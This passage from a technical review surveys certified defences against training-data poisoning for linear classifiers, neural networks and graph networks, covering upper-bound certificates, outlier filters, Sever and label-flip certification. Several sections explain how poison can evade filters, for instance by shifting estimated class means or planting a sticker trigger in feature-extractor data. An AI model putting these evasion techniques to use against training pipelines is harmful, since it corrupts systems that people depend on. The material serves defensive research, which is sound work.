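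A defender who only wants the upper bound can run more rounds, since U(θ) is valid for any θ. The version by Koh and colleagues runs some extra rounds before it starts collecting poison. Steinhardt and colleagues state their regret bound without a proof, but the certificate doesn't depend on it, because anyone can measure the gap by training on the candidate attack and subtracting the resulting loss from the upper bound.

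Exchanging the min and max sometimes loosens the bound only slightly, even when the gap does not vanish. In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) study databases that fit a straight line to predict where a key sits in a sorted list. The attacker inserts keys to increase the line's squared error. Sato et al. also exchange the max and min to obtain an upper bound. In 3,000 cases where they could also compute the optimal attack, the bound was at most 1.092 times the true maximum. Their attacker wants a high error on legitimate and poisoned keys together, so the problem has no equivalent of step (ii).

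### The slack from counting the poison's own loss

Proposition 1 closes the gap between U* and M, but step (ii) still leaves a gap between M and the clean loss. In the example with r = 1.5, that gap made up the entire certificate. Steinhardt and colleagues expect step (ii) to be fairly tight when the trained model fits the poison well, because the poison then adds little to the total loss.

Koh and colleagues explain that this fails when ε is small and no model fits both the clean data and the poison. The learner then minimises its loss by fitting the clean data and accepting a high loss on the few poisoned points, so the combined loss is high even though the classifier works well. This also weakens the candidate attack, because the algorithm designs it to maximise the combined loss. Koh and colleagues improved the attack by choosing a *decoy*, a harmful model that still fits most of the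 clean data, and allowing only poison that has a low loss under the decoy. They tested both versions on a spam filter whose defender removes points with a high training loss. With 3% poison, the original attack produced a test error of 10%, and the decoy version produced about 24%.

Maximising the clean loss directly would avoid the slack. Costa and colleagues attempt this for logistic regression, with no outlier filter and with the poison labels fixed in advance. The attacker then maximises the loss on the clean data while the learner minimises the loss on the combined data. Because these two losses differ, swapping min and max no longer gives a simple problem like minimising U(θ).

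Costa and colleagues instead write the learner's optimality condition into the problem as a constraint and use a solver that searches for the global maximum. The solver divides the search space into regions and computes an upper bound for each. The training sets were small, with at most about 1,380 points, and each run had a one-hour limit. Their reformulation gave much tighter upper bounds than the standard reformulation, but they report that certifying the global maximum remained difficult. Finding a damaging attack was far easier, and on seven of the eight datasets a local search took less than a second on average.

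Even an exact maximum of the clean loss would not give the worst error rate, because an attacker can make a classifier's probabilities worse without changing any more of its decisions. On a spam dataset in the same study, raising the poison from 5% to 20% of the clean training set increased the total clean loss from about 908 to 998, while the drop in test accuracy stayed at 26 or 27 percentage points.

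*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound on the number of poisoned points an attacker needs to make a convex learner produce a particular bad model. It also uses online convex optimisation to construct attacks that approach that model. In the one-feature example with r = 1.5, the attacker can bring θ down to 0 only if ε(r − 1) is at least 1, which requires ε to be at least 2, or 2,000 poisoned points for 1,000 clean ones. 100 points are therefore harmless, which the certificate of 0.15 does not show.

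### What happens when the filter discards clean data

Step (iii) replaces the real model θ̂ with the idealised model θ̃, which also trains on the clean points that the filter would have removed. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that this makes little difference unless the filter is aggressive enough to remove important clean points. However, their example threshold removes 30% of the data, and they plot their filters with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data. If each filter removes 30%, the two together remove between 30% and 60%, depending on how much they overlap. Koh and colleagues use a milder threshold that removes 5% of each class.

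By definition, θ̃ minimises the loss on all the clean data plus the surviving poison, so replacing θ̂ with θ̃ in this step can only lower the loss on those points. That is the wrong direction for an upper bound. The slack in step (ii) may make up for the difference, but is not guaranteed to.

There is a limit on the size of the error. On the points that survive the filter, θ̂ does at least as well as θ̃, because it minimises the loss on exactly those points. Any overall disadvantage must come from the discarded clean points. If D_out is the set of those points, the error is at most

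(1/n) [L(θ̂; D_out) − L(θ̃; D_out)].

Suppose the filter discards 30% of the clean data, and the real model's average loss on those points is 0.5 higher than the idealised model's. The error could then be as large as 0.15, more than the loss of 0.1 that Steinhardt and colleagues certify for the digits at ε = 0.3.

Filtering also increases the attacker's share of the data. Suppose the 3,902 poisoned digits at ε = 0.3 all lie inside F. If the filter removes 30% of the clean images, 9,105 remain, and the poison fraction in actual training is 3,902/9,105 = 0.43, but the computation of M still uses 0.3. With the 5% threshold and ε = 0.03, the fraction rises only to 0.032.

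Step (iii) can fail even without an attacker. Suppose that 70% of the positive points are at (1, 0) and 30% are at (0, 3), and that the negative points are their mirror images at (−1, 0) and (0, −3). The smaller group might be e-mails in a second language, with a different vocabulary. The mean of the positive class is (0.7, 0.9). The common points are 0.95 away from it and the rare ones 2.2, so a sphere filter with r = 1 removes exactly the rare 30%. A model trained on all the data can use the weights (1, 1/3) and have zero loss, so M is zero when ε = 0. The real defender trains only on the filtered data, where the second feature is always 0, so even a slight penalty on large weights makes that feature's weight zero. Every rare point then has a score of 0 and a loss of 1, and the true clean loss is 0.3.

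For a fixed filter, one can avoid the approximation by computing the bound with only the clean points inside F. The real defender trains on exactly those points plus the poison that passes the filter, so the proof no longer needs θ̃. The resulting certificate bounds the loss only on inputs that would pass the filter, and 30% or more of future inputs might not pass.

Koh and colleagues also assume that the filter discards no clean points, and they note that this favours the defender. An attacker might place the poison so that the filter removes especially useful clean examples. The attacker cannot influence which clean points a fixed filter removes. But if the defender computes the class means from the poisoned data, the attacker can shift those means and so affect which clean points are removed.

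## What the bound shows on real datasets, with a fixed filter and with a learned one

Steinhardt and colleagues computed their bound for support vector machines on four datasets, two of images and two of text. The table gives the sizes and error rates that Koh and colleagues reported for the same datasets a year later.

| Dataset | Task | Clean training points | Features | Features per point | Error without poison |
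|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.06 | 0.7% |
| Dogfish | photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.1 | 1.3% |
| Enron | spam and legitimate e-mail | 4,137 | 5,116 | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| IMDB | positive and negative film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3.6 | 11.9% |

The MNIST features are pixels, and the text features record which words occur. The Dogfish features are the outputs of Inception-v3, an image-recognition network that stays fixed while the linear classifier trains.

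### Images behind an oracle filter

The first experiments use the sphere and slab filters with the true class means. At ε = 0.3, the certified error is at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, if the approximations in steps (i) and (iii) hold.

The strongest attack that Steinhardt and colleagues found raised the error to only 4%, even though its combined training loss nearly equals the upper bound on both datasets, as Proposition 1 predicts. Counting the poison's own loss also adds little slack here. Except at small ε, the trained model fits the poison almost perfectly, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from clean points. Steinhardt and colleagues think the model fits the poison so well because any point that passes the filter is easy to fit without losing accuracy elsewhere.

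Most of the difference between 4% and the certified figures must then come from measuring hinge loss instead of errors, since a narrowly correct prediction adds to the loss but not to the error. An attack designed to cause errors rather than raise the loss might do somewhat more damage than 4%.

Two simpler attacks did clearly worse. One inserts copies of clean points with the opposite label. The other moves the poisoned points in small steps that raise the test loss, but it kept getting stuck where no small step could raise the loss further.

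### Text behind the same filter

On IMDB, 750 poisoned reviews (ε = 0.03) raise the test error from 12% to 23%. The attack succeeds even against the oracle filter, which no real defender could build. Enron is also much easier to attack than the image datasets.

For both text datasets there is a wide gap between the attack and the upper bound. The bound is too high because it allows fractional word counts, and the attack is too weak because finding the worst document with whole-number counts is a hard search problem. A commercial solver found approximate answers for Enron, but IMDB was too large even for that, so Steinhardt and colleagues solved the fractional problem and rounded the result at random. The 23% is therefore a lower limit on the damage an attacker can do on IMDB.

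### Why some datasets resist and others do not

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to two properties of the text data. First, the class means are close together compared with the spread of the points. A slab wide enough to keep most positive reviews therefore also keeps most negative ones, so a typical negative review with a positive label passes the filter. In MNIST-1-7, the classes are far enough apart for the slab to separate them.

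The second is the large number of irrelevant features, which give the attacker more room without moving the classes further apart. With 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, a typical clean point is √10,000 = 100 away from its class mean, because many small deviations add up. The sphere filter therefore needs a radius of about 100 to keep the clean data, and an attacker can move a poisoned point that whole distance along one feature that matters to the classifier. The slab filter prevents this only along the line through the class means.

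Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, turned this explanation into measurable quantities. They began with a single feature, where each class follows a bell curve with the same spread σ and the attacker may place points anywhere between −u and u. The learner chooses a threshold and which side of it to call positive. They prove that an optimal attack needs only the two endpoints, with positive labels at −u and negative labels at u.

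If u is large enough, the attack makes the learner swap the two sides, much as the weight became negative at r = 12 in the earlier one-feature example. With class means 4σ apart, the swap raises the error from 2.3% to 97.7%. Otherwise the poison can only shift the threshold, which does less harm. A large distance between the means relative to σ protects against both effects, because a swap then adds more to the learner's loss and few clean points lie near the threshold.

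For data with many features, Suya and colleagues train a classifier on the clean data and look at the scores it gives. They define three quantities:

- The *gap* is the difference between the average scores of the two classes.
- The *spread* is the standard deviation of the scores within a class.
- The *room* is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that permitted poison can have.

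They then ran four of the best-known attacks at ε = 0.03 on several datasets, with no outlier filter. All four did about equally well on most datasets, but results varied greatly between datasets. The table shows the results of the strongest attack on a support vector machine. Adult is a census dataset, and the last row is Enron without the 3% of e-mails closest to the decision boundary.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase in error (percentage points) | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ room |
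|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean error is a poor guide to vulnerability. A linear classifier gets more than a fifth of Adult wrong, yet poisoning adds only 3.2 points to its error. The filtered version of Enron is almost perfectly separable, yet poisoning raises its error sharply. Koh and colleagues had speculated that Enron and IMDB are easy to attack because they have more dimensions and are less linearly separable. The filtered Enron data are evidence against the separability explanation, if "separable" means that a linear classifier makes few mistakes. Enron lacks a wide gap between the classes relative to their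 spread.

Suya and colleagues also prove an upper bound that depends directly on the room. For the hinge loss, the error after the best possible attack is at most the clean model's loss plus ε(1 + room). This is U(θ) from the previous section, evaluated at the clean model, with a simple overestimate in place of the worst point's loss. The bound is far too loose to serve as a certificate. If we scale the scores so that the gap is 2, the room for MNIST 1–7 is about 8.7 and the poison term is 0.03 × 9.7 = 0.29, while the observed increase was 0.024. For Enron the poison term is about 6, which is too large to limit the error at all. The formula is more useful for ranking datasets than for limiting the error on any one.

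They then added the sphere and slab filters to Enron. The ratio of gap to room rose from 0.01 to 0.11, close to that of MNIST 4–9, but the attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. The filters left the ratio of gap to spread at 1.18, compared with 4.44 for MNIST 4–9. Restricting where the poison can go therefore did little to protect a dataset whose classes overlap this much.

Seven rows is a small sample, and Suya and colleagues say their results show correlation rather than causation. They do have some evidence for a causal link. The one-feature theorem is exact, and in a preliminary experiment on MNIST 1–7, gradually changing one factor while holding the other fixed gradually changed the vulnerability.

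### A filter that learns from the poisoned data

In practice the defender has to estimate the class means from the training set, poison included. The attacker can then move the filter.

In the earlier example, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), r = 3 and s = 2. If the classes are equally large and ε = 0.3, the attacker can label all the poison +1 and put it at (−1, 2.5). Both oracle filters would discard these points, which are 3.2 away from the true positive mean and have a slab score of 4. But the poison makes up 37.5% of the positive class, so it pulls the estimated positive mean to (0.25, 0.94), which is only 2.0 away from the poison. It also turns the line through the two means by 37 degrees. Along the new line, the poison is almost level with the estimated positive mean, so its slab score is only 0.1 and it passes both filters when they use the estimated means.

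With ε = 0.05, the same points make up only 9% of the positive class. The estimated mean moves to (0.82, 0.23), the slab score is 2.8, and the slab filter still discards the poison.

Steinhardt and colleagues found the same pattern on real data. At ε = 0.3, their attack raises the test error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40% and the hinge loss from 0.03 to 0.69. On Dogfish, it raises the error from 1% to 22%. Nearly all the poison is in one place, well outside the original feasible set, and the sphere filter alone is too permissive to remove it. With an oracle filter, which uses the true means, the certified limit for MNIST-1-7 at the same ε was 7%. Unless the poison fraction is small, a certificate for an oracle filter is therefore of little use in predicting how well a filter that a defender can build will work.

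Steinhardt and colleagues call MNIST-1-7 safe for ε up to 0.05 because the worst training loss they compute is 0.12. A loss that high still allows 12% error on a task where the clean error is about 1%. Koh and colleagues' attacks barely affected this dataset at ε = 0.03, so the true damage at such budgets may be much smaller.

### The 7×7 program and its missing guarantee

The previous section's shortcut for finding the worst poison works only for a fixed filter. For a two-class support vector machine, Steinhardt and colleagues found another way to search for the worst poison against a given θ.

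1. Treat the poison as a set of locations with weights, and allow fractional amounts at each location. This can only help the attacker.
2. Reduce the number of locations to four. If two poisoned points of the same class both have a positive hinge loss, the attacker can merge them at their weighted average. The hinge loss is a straight line in that range, so the average loss stays the same, and so does the class mean. The merged point also passes the filter, since F is convex once the means are fixed. Points with zero loss, whose only use is to shift the means, can merge in the same way. This leaves at most one point of each kind per class.
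3. Write down the inner products between seven vectors, namely the four poison locations, the two clean class means and θ. These determine the loss on the poison and whether it passes the filter. They fit in a 7×7 table, whether the data have 784 features or 89,527.
4. Fix the weights of the four locations. Each filter rule is then linear in the entries of the table. The table must also be positive semidefinite, which is the condition for its entries to be inner products of actual vectors. Maximising the loss under these rules is a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem that standard software can solve.
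5. Try many random choices of the four weights and keep the one with the highest loss.

The method loses its guarantee at step 5. An upper bound must be at least as large as the true maximum over all weights, but the largest result from a random sample can fall below that maximum. The computed bound may therefore be lower than the loss that some attack can cause. Only three of the weights can vary freely, since they have a fixed sum, so a large sample should come close. But without a proven margin for the error, the result is an estimate of the worst case rather than a strict certificate, even at ε = 0.05.

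Proposition 1 also no longer applies when the filter is learned. Its proof requires the average of two permitted attacks to be permitted too. That may not hold with a learned filter, because each attack shifts the filter and passes only the version it has shifted. A gap can then remain between the upper and lower bounds however long the algorithm runs.

Exact answers are hard to find for linear classifiers in other settings too. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can change only training labels and wants to change how one test point is classified. They prove that computing how many label changes a dataset can withstand is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, so they compute a lower and an upper bound instead.

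The semidefinite program is still useful for finding attacks. Koh and colleagues attacked the same kind of filter on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3 by adjusting the poison in small steps. The error rose by 1.1 percentage points when they ignored the poison's effect on the filter and by 7.5 points when they accounted for it. The semidefinite program had found an attack that raised the error by 39 points. Koh and colleagues say poor tuning may explain their smaller increases.

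### Five common filters at 3% poison

Koh and colleagues regard a budget of 30% as unrealistic and limit the attacker to 3%. They tested five filters, all fitted to the poisoned data and set to discard 5% of each class:

- the sphere filter
- the slab filter
- a loss filter, which first trains a model on everything and discards the points with the highest loss
- a filter based on singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and discards points that lie far outside them
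- a nearest-neighbour filter, which discards points that are far from their fifth-closest neighbour.

An attack counted as a success only if it raised the error substantially under all five filters. Even under the most effective filter, 3% poison (124 e-mails) raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron, and the error on IMDB rose from 12% to 29%. On Dogfish it rose from 1% to 8%. These results agree with the 2017 certificates, which had offered some protection for the two image datasets at small budgets and none for the text datasets.

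The filters failed for reasons that aren't specific to these attacks. An outlier filter removes points that are unlike the rest of the data. This works well for accidental errors, which occur independently, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned points. Several of the filters are so sensitive to small groups of points that they treat a cluster of similar poisoned points as normal, however far it is from the clean data. The nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters added almost no protection against the attacks.

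The sphere and slab filters are stable at 3% poison because the class means hardly move. This stability also lets an attacker predict the feasible set and stay inside it, and on the text datasets that set has plenty of room for poisoned points.

The loss filter relies on poisoned points having high loss under the trained model. But if the attack has worked, the model has changed to fit the poison, and some clean points have high loss instead.

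On Enron, under the sphere filter, a stronger penalty on large weights generally made poisoning more damaging, even though it limits the influence of any single point. A heavily penalised model has less freedom to fit the poison and the clean data at once, so it fits the clean data less well. Koh and colleagues conclude that their attacks do not depend on overfitting, which a stronger penalty would have reduced.

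They also doubt that a better outlier detector would solve the problem. Even if the clean data follow a bell curve and the defender has a perfect model of it, an attacker can add points that are each plausible but together skew the averages substantially.

A defender might do better than in these experiments. Koh and colleagues tested the filters one at a time, but a defender could combine them. The attacker also knew the training procedure. When the defender switched to a different loss function or trained with a single pass over the data, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter became much more effective.

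### The reply from robust statistics

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. Its methods address these failures by examining the combined effect of the suspicious points, instead of judging each one by its distance from the mean.

In the earlier example with 10,000 features, clean points lie about 100 away from their mean. If 1% of the data is poison, all of it 100 away in the same direction, the sphere filter finds nothing because no point is unusually far out. Yet the poison moves the mean by 1, which is one standard deviation. It also raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100, so a filter that searches for the direction with the largest variance will find it at once.

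To escape such a filter, the attacker must keep the added variance to about 1. With 1% poison, the points can then be at most about 10 from the mean, and they move it by only 0.1. In general the shift is about √ε standard deviations regardless of the number of features, whereas with the sphere filter it was ε√d for d features.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply this idea to training. (Steinhardt is one of the co-authors.) Their algorithm works as follows:

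1. Train a model on all the remaining data in the usual way.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each training point. For the hinge loss, this is −yx if the point has a positive loss and zero otherwise.
3. Subtract the average gradient and find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each point a score equal to the square of its gradient's component in that direction, and discard points with the highest scores.
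5. Repeat until the variance is small enough.

Poison can change the model substantially only if its gradients are large and point in a common direction, and such gradients produce a large variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, the algorithm returns a nearly optimal model with probability at least 9/10. The excess loss is at most proportional to σ√ε times the size of the region of permitted weights, where σ² limits the variance of the clean gradients in any direction. The number of features does not appear in this bound, which holds even if the attacker replaces points as well as adding them. For a non-convex loss, the theorem guarantees only a point where the loss is nearly flat, which need not be a good model.

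The main assumption is that σ is small, meaning that the clean gradients do not vary much in any direction, for any permitted weights. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real datasets often have a few directions of large variance. An attacker can hide poison in such a direction, among clean points that are just as far out. The algorithm also needs a value for σ. Because σ describes the clean data, a defender who has only the mixed data must assume a value.

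Their theorem for classification with hinge loss has stricter conditions and a weaker result. The bound on excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 for ε = 0.01. The theorem also needs on the order of d/ε training points. For Enron that is about 500,000 e-mails, before constants and logarithmic factors, but the dataset has only 4,137. Finally, the theorem requires that not too many inputs lie close to any one plane. Word counts violate this, because most e-mails do not contain a given rare word and so lie on the plane where its count is zero.

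In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues made a similar criticism of earlier work of this kind, whose results describe how the error behaves as datasets grow but do not give a useful number for a particular dataset. Their 2017 certificate gives such a number, but only for the dataset it is computed for.

In experiments, Sever did much better than its theory guarantees. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it on Enron with 96 variants of an attack from Koh and colleagues. At ε = 0.01, its highest error was 7.34%, while the highest errors of the other filters ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. At ε = 0.03, its highest error rose to 13.53%. The filter missed some of the poison at first because the first model classified it correctly, which made its gradient zero. Sever could detect this poison only after other poison was removed. Of the 48 attacks they examined more closely, six caused this problem, and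 a third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less on all six.

These figures are only a lower limit on the damage, because the attacks on Enron were not designed to defeat Sever. The tests also favoured the defender, because the tested version used the true ε to set the share of data it discarded in each round, and Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded. Discarding a fixed share in each round is also simpler than the procedure in the proof. Koh and colleagues called the algorithm promising and suggested trying to break it.

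### Testing a design and guaranteeing a deployed model

The 2017 bound cannot provide a guarantee for a deployed model, because computing it requires the clean data. Running the algorithm on the data as received would treat any poison already present as clean, so the resulting bound would apply only to the harm from further poison.

Steinhardt and colleagues propose that a developer test a defence on well-known datasets and then use it elsewhere with more confidence. The more similar the datasets are, the more confidence is justified, but the results of Suya and colleagues show that superficial similarity is not enough. MNIST 1–7 and MNIST 4–9 both contain same-sized handwritten digits from the same collection, yet without a filter the same poisoning budget adds 2.4 points of error to one and 6.6 to the other.

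A deployed defender can still carry out a weaker check after training. As in step (ii), the clean points that passed the filter have a total loss no higher than that of all the points that passed. Each discarded point counts as at most one mistake. Suppose the filter discards 5% of the data, the average hinge loss on the rest is 0.05, and the defender assumes that ε is at most 0.03. The classifier then gets at most about 10% of the clean training points wrong, whatever the attacker did. This calculation needs no clean data and no convexity, but it applies only to the model already trained and cannot rule out that later poison will produce a much worse one.

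## Where the proof uses convexity and what fails without it

The check at the end of the last section works for any model, convex or not, but only three of the seven steps in the 2017 proof apply unchanged to neural networks. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | What it relies on | For a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss ≈ clean training loss | concentration | needs a separate argument |
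| Clean loss ≤ loss on clean data plus poison | the loss is never negative | holds |
| Loss of the trained model = minimum over θ | training reaches the global minimum | no guarantee |
| Max–min ≤ min–max | nothing | holds |
| The worst attack on a fixed θ repeats one point | the total loss is a sum, and the filter is fixed | holds |
| Finding that point | the score is linear in x, and F is easy to search | hard in general |
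| Upper bound close to M | an algorithm with low regret | no guarantee |

### The steps that need convexity

The certificate fails for neural networks because of the third row. Steinhardt and colleagues use M, a minimum over all θ, in place of the trained model's loss. The two are equal only if training reaches the global minimum, which is a reasonable assumption for a convex loss. With a neural network, U(θ) is still an upper bound on M, but the trained model's loss may be higher than M. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could interfere with training and "cause the defender to end up in a bad local minimum". They add that their algorithm might still be useful for generating attacks on such models.

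Finding the worst point in F depends instead on how the model's score varies with x. For a linear classifier, the search minimises y⟨θ,x⟩, which is linear in x. This is easy over a convex set, and Steinhardt and colleagues note that it is often possible over discrete sets too. A network's score is a complicated function of x, so a search may stop at a point that is bad but not the worst. The computed value of U(θ) is then too low and may not be a valid upper bound. This error is more serious than failing to find the best θ, which only makes the bound looser.

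A defender could replace the exact maximum with a proven overestimate, and U(θ) would still be a valid bound on M. Methods for verifying networks against altered test inputs produce such overestimates. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* that exact verification is NP-hard even when the network's weights are fixed, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

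Proposition 1 assumes a convex loss, but its proof never uses convexity directly. The proof compares two averages, and the comparison holds for any regret. Convexity matters because it makes low regret achievable. Without it, a gap between the upper bound and M can remain even if both players optimise perfectly.

Suppose the learner can choose only between two models, A and B, which both have zero loss on the clean data. Half of the feasible poison has a loss of 1 under A and 0 under B, and the other half has the reverse. Let ε = 0.1. If the learner commits first, the attacker uses only the poison that has a loss of 1 under the chosen model, and the total loss is 0.1. If the attacker moves first, the best attack is an even mix, and the total loss is 0.05 whichever model the learner picks. More data would not narrow this gap. With a convex loss, the learner could also choose the midpoint between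 A and B, which would have zero loss on the clean data and at most 0.5 on either kind of poison. If the learner committed first, the total loss would then be at most 0.05.

### A loss with two valleys

Poison can do harm just by changing where training stops. For example, a model might have a single weight θ and the same loss curve for every clean point. The curve has a deep valley at θ = 1, where the loss is 0, and a shallow one at θ = −1, where it is 0.5, with a nearly flat stretch between them. The filter lets through only one kind of poison, with a loss of max(0, 1 + θ), and ε is 0.1. Each loss is linear between the rows of the table.

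| θ | Clean loss | 0.1 × poison loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0 (start) | 0.825 | 0.10 | 0.925 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

The defender trains by gradient descent, which moves θ in small steps that lower the loss. On the clean data alone, the loss falls to the right of the starting point at a rate of 0.05, so training moves right and ends at θ = 1, where the loss is 0. The poison adds an upward slope of 0.1, so the combined loss falls to the left instead. Training then ends at θ = −1, where the clean loss is 0.5.

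Only one attack is possible in this example, and the lowest combined loss under it is 0.2, at θ = 1, so M = 0.2. The trained model's loss is 0.5, or 2.5 times M.

At θ = −1 the poison has zero loss, so the loss filter described earlier would miss it. With ε = 0.04, the poison is too weak to reverse the slope, and training still ends at θ = 1. As ε passes 0.05, the clean loss after training jumps from 0 to 0.5.

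This defender can easily fix the problem by training from several starting points and keeping the model with the lowest combined loss. One of the runs would probably find θ = 1. Restarts are also a useful precaution for a network with millions of weights, but they do not prove that any run has found the global minimum.

### If the training loss is near zero anyway

One might object that bad local minima hardly matter, because large networks usually reach a training loss close to zero. If a network does so on the poisoned data, then its loss on the clean part must be small too. Step (ii) holds for every θ, wherever it came from. With no filter, it gives

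average clean loss ≤ (1 + ε) × average loss on the combined data.

This is an inference from the proof, not a result that Steinhardt and colleagues state.

Classification networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the network gets a point wrong, it gave the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that point is at least 0.69. Suppose the average loss on the combined data is 0.01 and the defender assumes that ε is at most 0.03. The average clean loss is then at most 0.0103, and the network gets at most 0.0103/0.69 = 1.5% of the clean training points wrong. The defender has to measure the loss with the finished weights, because the running average from training includes losses from earlier weights.

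The bound becomes more useful if the defender fixes a threshold in advance and rejects every model whose combined loss exceeds it. Any model that passes then has a low clean training loss, whatever the attacker did. In the two-valley example, a threshold of 0.3 would reject the model at θ = −1. The attacker can still waste the defender's training run. Sosnin and colleagues list this as one possible aim, a denial-of-service attack that keeps the model from converging. The threshold therefore limits the harm from accepted models but, unlike the 2017 certificate, doesn't guarantee that training produces an acceptable one.

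The objection is weaker for language models. Their training loss stays well above zero because even a perfect model of a language often can't predict the next word with certainty. A small rise caused by poison would therefore be hard to notice.

For networks that do reach near-zero loss, the problem is instead step (i), the assumption that clean training loss is close to test loss. In the earlier newsletter example, 30 copies are marked as spam and 30 as legitimate. If all 60 are identical, any classifier gets at least 30 of the 1,030 training e-mails wrong, so the defender sees a training error of at least 2.9%. But if every copy greets its recipient by name, a sufficiently flexible network can memorise all 60 labels. The training error is then zero, but the network could classify the next subscriber's copy as either spam or legitimate, so training loss is no longer a reliable guide to test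 loss.

### Training only the last layer

Training only a linear classifier on top of a network with fixed weights recovers convexity. The fixed network, the feature extractor, turns each input x into a list of numbers φ(x). The hinge loss is convex in the weights of the linear layer, so the 2017 proof applies with φ(x) in place of x. The Dogfish experiments did this with Inception-v3 as the extractor.

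The certificate then covers only poison in the last layer's training data. It assumes that nobody tampered with the data used to train the feature extractor, which is usually a much larger collection from many more sources. If an attacker poisons that collection so that any photograph with a small yellow sticker gets the features of a typical dog, a linear layer trained on clean photographs will classify a fish with a sticker as a dog. The certificate remains correct, because it concerns the average loss on ordinary photographs, but it does not protect against this attack.

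The computation lets the attacker choose any list of features that passes the filter, even though there may be no photograph with those features. This can make the bound overestimate the damage, but never underestimate it. The guarantee no longer holds if the defender later fine-tunes the extractor along with the last layer, because the loss is then non-convex again.

### Infinitely wide networks

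The other way to recover convexity is to use the *neural tangent kernel*. For each input x, one can compute how the network's output would change if each weight changed slightly, which gives one number per weight. The kernel Q(x, x′) is the inner product of the lists of these numbers for x and x′, averaged over random starting weights. Roughly, it measures how much a training step on x changes the output for x′.

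These lists normally change as the network trains. The wider the layers are, the less any single weight has to change, and in the limit of infinite width the lists stay fixed. Training the network is then equivalent to training a linear classifier on fixed features. This is also a frozen-feature method, but an attacker cannot poison the extractor because it consists of random starting weights that do not depend on any data.

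With the hinge loss and a penalty on the last layer's weights, the infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with kernel Q. Its score for a test input t is Σ yᵢαᵢQ(t, xᵢ), summed over the training points. Training chooses each coefficient αᵢ between 0 and a constant C, and a small C corresponds to a heavy penalty.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) was the first to derive poisoning certificates from this kernel. It dealt with attackers who alter features, and its certificates are incomplete. Sabanayagam and colleagues then found an exact method for label flips:

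1. Write the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses which labels to flip, up to the budget, and tries to push the score of one test point across zero. The coefficients αᵢ must be the result of training on the flipped labels.
2. Replace "the result of training" with the optimality conditions of the support vector machine. This step needs convexity. In a non-convex problem, a poor local minimum can satisfy such conditions as well.
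3. Turn every product of two unknowns into linear inequalities with the help of new variables. In some of these products, one factor is a label, which can only be +1 or −1. The others come from the optimality conditions and only require that one of two quantities be zero, which a yes-or-no variable can express. Neither change involves any approximation.
4. Solve the resulting mixed-integer linear program. If the worst score still has its original sign, no permitted set of flips changes the prediction. Otherwise, an attack exists.

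The last step is NP-hard and has three yes-or-no variables per labelled point, so the method can handle only a few hundred labelled points. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore tested it mainly on graph neural networks, which often train on few labels. Such a network classifies linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another, using the features of each item and its neighbours. The datasets include the citation graphs Cora-ML and Citeseer, a graph of political blogs and synthetic graphs with 200 items.

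One version of Cora-ML keeps only the two largest classes, with ten training labels each, so a budget of 5% allows one flipped label. The certified accuracy, the share of test items that the network still classifies correctly whichever label is flipped, was 79.1% for the best architecture (APPNP), 52.8% for another (GraphSAGE), and 22.7% for an ordinary network that ignores the links. With four flipped labels, no prediction of any architecture could be certified. Since the method is exact, every test item has some set of four flips that changes its prediction, at least at infinite width.

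In these figures, the attacker can choose different flips for each test item. In practice the attacker poisons the training set once, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed how many of 50 test predictions can survive a single set of flips aimed at all of them. With four flips, over 40% of the predictions survived for each architecture they plotted, although none was certifiable individually. For a standard graph network, the surviving share was 86.4% with one flip, 55.6% with two and 46.8% with three. For two other architectures, going from one flip to two lowered the share by over 25 percentage points, but going from four to five lowered it by only 0.8. Sabanayagam and colleagues have not found the cause of this plateau.

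### Scaling up to MNIST and CIFAR-10

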